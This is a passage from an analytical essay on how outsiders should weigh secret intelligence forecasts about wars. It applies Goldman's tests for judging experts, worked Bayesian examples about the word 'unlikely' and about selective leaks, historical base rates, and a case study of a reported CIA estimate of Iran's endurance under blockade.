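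It can be reasonable to prefer secret information, since a classified paper may draw on better sources. How reasonable depends on what governments classify, and they classify a great deal. According to Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, Thomas Kean, the Republican who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified. Blanton has an interest in this point because his organisation exists to get documents released, but Kean had less of one. The remaining quarter is secret because publication might do harm, for instance by exposing an informant, and that has little to do with whether its forecasts are good.

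### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

People who do have access face a different problem. Late in 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who had worked on Vietnam at the Pentagon, told Henry Kissinger, soon to be Richard Nixon's national security adviser, what it would be like to get clearances above top secret. Ellsberg had held such clearances himself, and he recounts the conversation in his memoir, *Secrets* (2002).

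Daniel Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without knowing what officials knew. After a couple of weeks, he would start to think that everyone without the clearances was a fool. It would take him two or three years to realise how often the secret material was wrong or incomplete. By then he would find it hard to learn from anyone who lacked access, because instead of listening he would be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew, and deciding what to tell them and how to mislead them.

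Two years later, Ellsberg writes, he urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, and Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from it. Ellsberg isn't a neutral witness, since he leaked that history to the press in 1971 and Kissinger became one of his fiercest critics. He was also recalling a conversation from more than thirty years before. Still, he was describing his own experience as much as predicting Kissinger's, and the mechanism is plausible. If it is common, clearances could make some officials worse at forecasting how wars end, because much of the evidence is public and many of the people who understand it have no clearance.

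### Distrust after Iraq

Some readers treat every official claim about intelligence as false. An article on War Room, an Army War College website, describes an anxious citizen who lies awake wondering whether the estimates of Iran's nuclear capability are right. That doubt is fair after Iraq, but an unreliable source still provides some information, so it makes sense to give its claims less weight. Automatically believing the opposite lets officials determine a reader's opinions as much as believing everything does.

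The briefing about the fake Russian film shows how easily reasonable doubt about one claim can spread to a better-supported one. On 3 February 2022 Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, pressed the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence of the plot. Price answered that the evidence was the information the government had just declassified. Lee replied that he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the assurances that Kabul would not fall. He was right that a spokesman's statement isn't evidence, and the film never appeared. But the same government was also saying that Russia was ready to invade, and satellite pictures and more than 100,000 soldiers near the border supported that claim. Anyone who doubted the invasion because they doubted the film was proved wrong three weeks later.

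## How should an outsider weigh an assessment that is not public?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considered a listener who hears two apparent experts disagree and knows too little about the subject to judge between them. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their records. An outsider who hears that classified assessments contradict most scholars is in much the same position, but can't examine the reasons behind the assessments.

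### Which of Goldman's tests survive secrecy?

Secrecy weakens arguments more than any other evidence an outsider could use. Even in an open debate, a novice can rarely check the experts' premises, but Goldman thought the novice could learn something from how the debate went. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Secrecy makes this test less reliable, because the law may forbid an analyst to give a good answer, and an official with no answer can hint that a classified one exists. The test becomes a little more useful when reasons leak along with the conclusion. The leaks about Iran, for example, included the analysts' point that the opposition was fragmented, which any Iran scholar could check.

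Agreement among experts still counts, but often for less than it seems to. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. He showed that a second person's agreement is evidence only if that person would be less likely to agree when the first was wrong. Suppose a scholar would agree with a CIA forecast 90% of the time if it were right and 45% of the time if it were wrong. Her agreement doubles the odds that it is right. A cabinet secretary who would repeat the forecast 90% of the time either way leaves the odds unchanged. Agencies that read one another's drafts fall somewhere in between. RUSI's commentary on the Iran war mentions a growing number of reports with a "consistent analysis that the regime is not in danger". That consistency is weaker evidence if the writers all relied on the same intercepts.

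Few people can appraise the analysts. Outsiders with clearances, such as members of the congressional intelligence committees, are best placed to do so. *Should we Defer to Secret Evidence?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests giving access to unusually trustworthy people, such as judges with life tenure, or creating offices like that of an auditor-general, whose holder could signal whether a claim is justified. A reply to the post points out that opposition politicians add little if they agree with the policy or fear looking unpatriotic. A senator's endorsement of a president's claim is therefore strongest as evidence when the senator dislikes the war.

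A novice can judge an assessor's interests without seeing classified material, so secrecy affects this test least. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers should therefore give little weight to a company's praise of its own drug, but a lot to its criticism. Similarly, a listener learns little when a defence secretary says that his own war is going well, because he would probably say so either way. Goldman also warned that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract money, and that novices will struggle to notice. This could apply to both intelligence agencies and think tanks, since both need funding.

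Goldman thought that experts' past records might be the novice's best evidence. He gives the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can predict it now, but on the day anybody there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Everybody also eventually learns how a war ends. But the novice has to know what the expert predicted too, and agencies keep most of their predictions secret for decades, while the forecasts that do come out are not a fair sample.

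All five tests concern the experts, not the question they disagree about. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper that criticises Goldman's approach, still grants that novices are very unlikely to settle the question themselves, because training gives experts a large advantage. This is probably too pessimistic for the outcome of a war, because much of the evidence is public and a reader who has followed a war for a year has an opinion worth starting from.

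### The case for deferring

The simplest argument for deferring to the analysts is that they can read the same newspapers and journals as everyone else, and intercepts too. If they reason at least as well as an outsider does, their forecast already accounts for everything she knows, so she should adopt it. If her forecast is 50% and theirs is 30%, moving only to 40% would give weight to an opinion that contains nothing they haven't already considered.

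This argument is strong when the question is whether an army is about to move. It is weaker for the outcome of a war, partly because the extra evidence may not bear on the question. A secret count of missile launchers does little to help forecast whether a parliament will keep paying for a war, so on that subject the analysts deserve about as much weight as a good scholar. Extra evidence can also mislead, as Russia's invasion plan may have misled US analysts about Kyiv. And the analysts don't always use all the evidence the reader has, since by convention they don't forecast what the president will do.

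A reader who defers to the assessment can easily count the public evidence twice. Suppose she starts by giving a ceasefire a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, and then reads news that halves the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. The analysts start at the same odds and read the same news, but they also see a secret report that halves the odds again, to 1 to 4, or 20%. When she hears their forecast, she should move to 20%. If she instead treats it as new evidence and multiplies their odds by her own, she gets 1 to 8, or 11%. If the analysts had no secret report, their forecast would be 33%, and the same mistake would take her down to 20% although she had learned nothing new.

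The argument for deferring also depends on the analysts reasoning well, which readers must take on trust when there is no published record. The Overcoming Bias post quotes the law professor Stuart Benjamin, who asked when the public should defer to self-serving statements by people with access to more information. People who doubted the government were right that Lyndon Johnson's administration had misrepresented the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which it used to justify war in Vietnam. But many people also wrongly believed that Julius Rosenberg, whom the US executed in 1953 for spying for the Soviet Union, was innocent. In both cases the government was well placed to know the facts, which makes the Tonkin case more worrying for anyone inclined to trust official forecasts.

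The post proposes punishing officials whose deceptions later come to light, with heavier penalties for deceptions that were less likely to be caught. If one false claim in ten comes to light, the penalty would have to be about ten times as heavy as if all of them did. This might deter lying, but it would be a bad way to treat forecasts, because an honest forecaster is sometimes wrong.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar raises a different objection in *Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. He argues that public opinion can restrain a government only if citizens are able to form opinions independent of its direction, whether or not they do. This is a reason for a reader to write down her own estimate before adjusting it for the official one, though it is no reason to think that the analysts are wrong. She can also check later which estimate was closer.

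### What is the word "unlikely" worth?

Suppose public evidence persuades a reader that a government at war has a 50% chance of falling within a year. She then hears that intelligence analysts called this "unlikely". How much she should change her estimate depends on how often analysts use that word for events that happen and for events that don't. Say they call a government's fall "unlikely" in 80% of the cases where it doesn't happen and 30% of the cases where it does. All the numbers in this example are invented.

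Imagine 200 governments in this position. If the reader's 50% is right, 100 fall and 100 survive. The analysts say "unlikely" about 30 of the governments that fall and 80 of the survivors. Since 30 of those 110 governments fall, the reader should now put the chance of a fall at 30/110, or about 27%. She can get the same answer from odds by multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 1 by 0.30/0.80, which gives 0.375, and converting that back into a probability (0.375/1.375).

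This puts her inside the range of 20% to 45% that "unlikely" covers on the official scale, so here the calculation and simple deference give much the same answer. They differ when the evidence behind the word is poor. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* notes that the leaked Defense Intelligence Agency paper on the June 2025 strikes, like most early damage assessments, rested on limited and potentially incorrect information. If analysts working that quickly said "unlikely" in 60% of the cases where an event didn't happen and 45% of the cases where it did, the reader would move only from 50% to 43%.

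The percentages also have to come from cases the public saw as even chances, because easy cases would make the word seem more informative than it is.

### When only one verdict would leak

Suppose three agencies each judged the question, with the same 80% and 30% rates and independent errors. Suppose also that officials who oppose the war will leak any verdict of "unlikely", and that nobody will leak anything else. The reader hears that one agency said "unlikely" and nothing about the other two.

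If the government is going to fall, each agency has a 70% chance of not saying "unlikely", so the chance that at least one of the three says it is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. If the government is going to survive, each agency has a 20% chance of not saying it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The reader was therefore likely to hear of an "unlikely" verdict either way. Starting from 50%, she should put the chance of the government falling at 0.657/(0.657 + 0.992), or about 40%.

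The table gives the chance she would reach if she knew what all three agencies had said.

| Agencies that said "unlikely" | Chance of this if the government falls | Chance of this if it survives | Resulting chance that it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 0.8% | 98% |
| One | 44.1% | 9.6% | 82% |
| Two | 18.9% | 38.4% | 33% |
| Three | 2.7% | 51.2% | 5% |
| At least one | 65.7% | 99.2% | 40% |

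If the leaked verdict was the only "unlikely" of the three, the reader should have raised her estimate to 82%, but taking the leak at face value would have lowered it to 27%.

The answer depends on how reliably verdicts leak. If each "unlikely" verdict has only a one-in-ten chance of getting out, the reader should end up at about 28%, because a leak is then much more likely when all three agencies said "unlikely" than when only one did. The answer also depends on how independently the agencies worked. If they all copied one agency's view, she should end up at 27% whether she hears of one "unlikely" verdict or all three, whereas hearing of all three would take her to 5% if the agencies had worked independently.

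Leaks about the Iran war have tended to be unwelcome to the president, including the February report on regime change that Price and Jalonick described and the July assessment of Iran's negotiating position that Asharq Al-Awsat summarised. The problem is probably milder than in the example, though. The February report came from the National Intelligence Council, so the leakers weren't choosing one agency's verdict from three. Administration officials would also have had good reason to publicise a hopeful assessment if one had existed.

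### Starting from a base rate

The record of past wars is a good starting point for the reader's 50%. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. The stronger side won 71.5% of these wars, but its share of wins fell steadily over time.

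The last column of the table shows the chance of winning that a reader should give the stronger side after hearing analysts call its victory "unlikely". It again uses the invented rates of 80% and 30%.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | After hearing "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 74% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 59% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 41% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 26% |
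| All, 1800–2003 | 200 | 71.5% | 48% |

The analysts' judgment shifts the reader's estimate by 14 to 24 percentage points, but her choice of historical period can shift it by twice as much. The most recent period is the natural choice, but it contains only 43 wars, so its 48.8% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The two sides' shares also add up to 100%, which leaves out draws, although the Korean War ended in something close to one. If the analysts based their judgment mostly on the same historical record, the reader should stay closer to the base rate to avoid counting that record twice.

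Counting soldiers and people is a crude way to measure strength. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard measure of relative military power was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, many of which stop short of war. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and its improvement over guessing was about ten times as large. That may still be modest, but it suggests that people who forecast wars from simple totals are ignoring useful information. Arreguin-Toft argues that the interaction between the two sides' strategies matters more than their strength.

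A base rate is useful only if the past cases resemble the present one. For forecasts of war between countries, Rao (2026) recommends in *Revenge of the Experts* looking only at countries already in a crisis. Most pairs of countries have no quarrel, so the rate for all pairs makes almost any warning look alarmist. Since 1945, 17% of international crises have reached full-scale war. Crises that began with a violent act led to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with a non-violent military move such as a mobilisation.

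These rates concern escalation, not victory, but the same care applies to how wars end. To judge whether bombing will bring down a government, a reader should start from past bombing campaigns like the ones Robert Pape studied, which seldom did so, rather than from all wars between strong and weak states. Few bombing campaigns have aimed to topple a government, so the rate will be rough, and the reader should let an assessment change her estimate more than she would if the rate rested on hundreds of cases.

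### Six questions to ask

Readers seldom have enough information to calculate how much a reported assessment should change their views, but a few questions can help them decide whether the change should be large or small.

1. Is the forecast about whether a war will start, who will win the fighting, how long it will last or who will govern afterwards?
2. By what date is the event supposed to happen?
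3. What does the forecast assume, especially about American policy? The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the February report on Iran left it unclear whether analysts had studied the same campaign that the US went on to fight.
4. Which agency wrote it, how confident were its analysts, and how did the public hear of it?
5. Did anyone with access disagree?
6. Who gains from its release, and would the public have heard about the opposite verdict?

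An outsider could apply these tests to the CIA analysis of the US blockade of Iran's ports, which The Philadelphia Inquirer described on 7 May 2026. Analysts thought that Iran could hold out for 90 to 120 days, or possibly longer, before its economic hardship became "more severe".

The estimate was about an economy, so it does not cover any of the four parts of the first question. The closest part is how long the war would last, but leaders can endure hardship without conceding. The time limit was unusually clear and ran out between early August and early September. The main condition was that the blockade would stay in place and keep working. One official said Iran might last longer if it could move oil by rail through Central Asia. Iran was also storing oil on empty tankers and slowing production to keep its wells in working order. Satellites and informants can observe much of this, so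 the CIA probably had a real advantage over outsiders in estimating the number of days.

The CIA wrote the paper, and the article gave no confidence level. Four people familiar with the paper agreed on its contents. By Goldman's test, their agreement is good evidence of those contents, but it doesn't make the estimate any more likely to be right.

One official thought that Iran could endure far more than the CIA estimated, because similar regimes had lasted years under embargoes and air attack. Anyone can check that base rate. When the reporters asked for comment, a senior intelligence official instead described "accelerating systemic economic collapse", but did not give a different number of days.

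Readers have little reason to suspect that the leakers picked the gloomiest of several papers, even though the leak helped people who doubted the president's optimism. The White House was arguing in public that Iran was losing $500 million a day and could not go on, so it would presumably have mentioned a shorter estimate of how long Iran could hold out if it had one.

Suppose a reader in May thought there was a 50% chance that the blockade would make Iran accept Washington's main demands by early September. She might guess that the CIA would produce an estimate like this in 60% of the cases where Iran was going to hold out and in 40% of the cases where it was going to give in. Her probability would then fall to 40%, a small change because the CIA's estimate was only indirectly about her question. The record of other regimes under embargo, which was available without the leak, should probably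 have lowered it further.

By early September Iran had not accepted the demands, and officials who had reviewed new intelligence thought more sanctions might provoke it to escalate in the short term, according to Ynet. The accuracy of the CIA's own estimate is harder to judge, because the public never learned how much hardship would have counted as "more severe".
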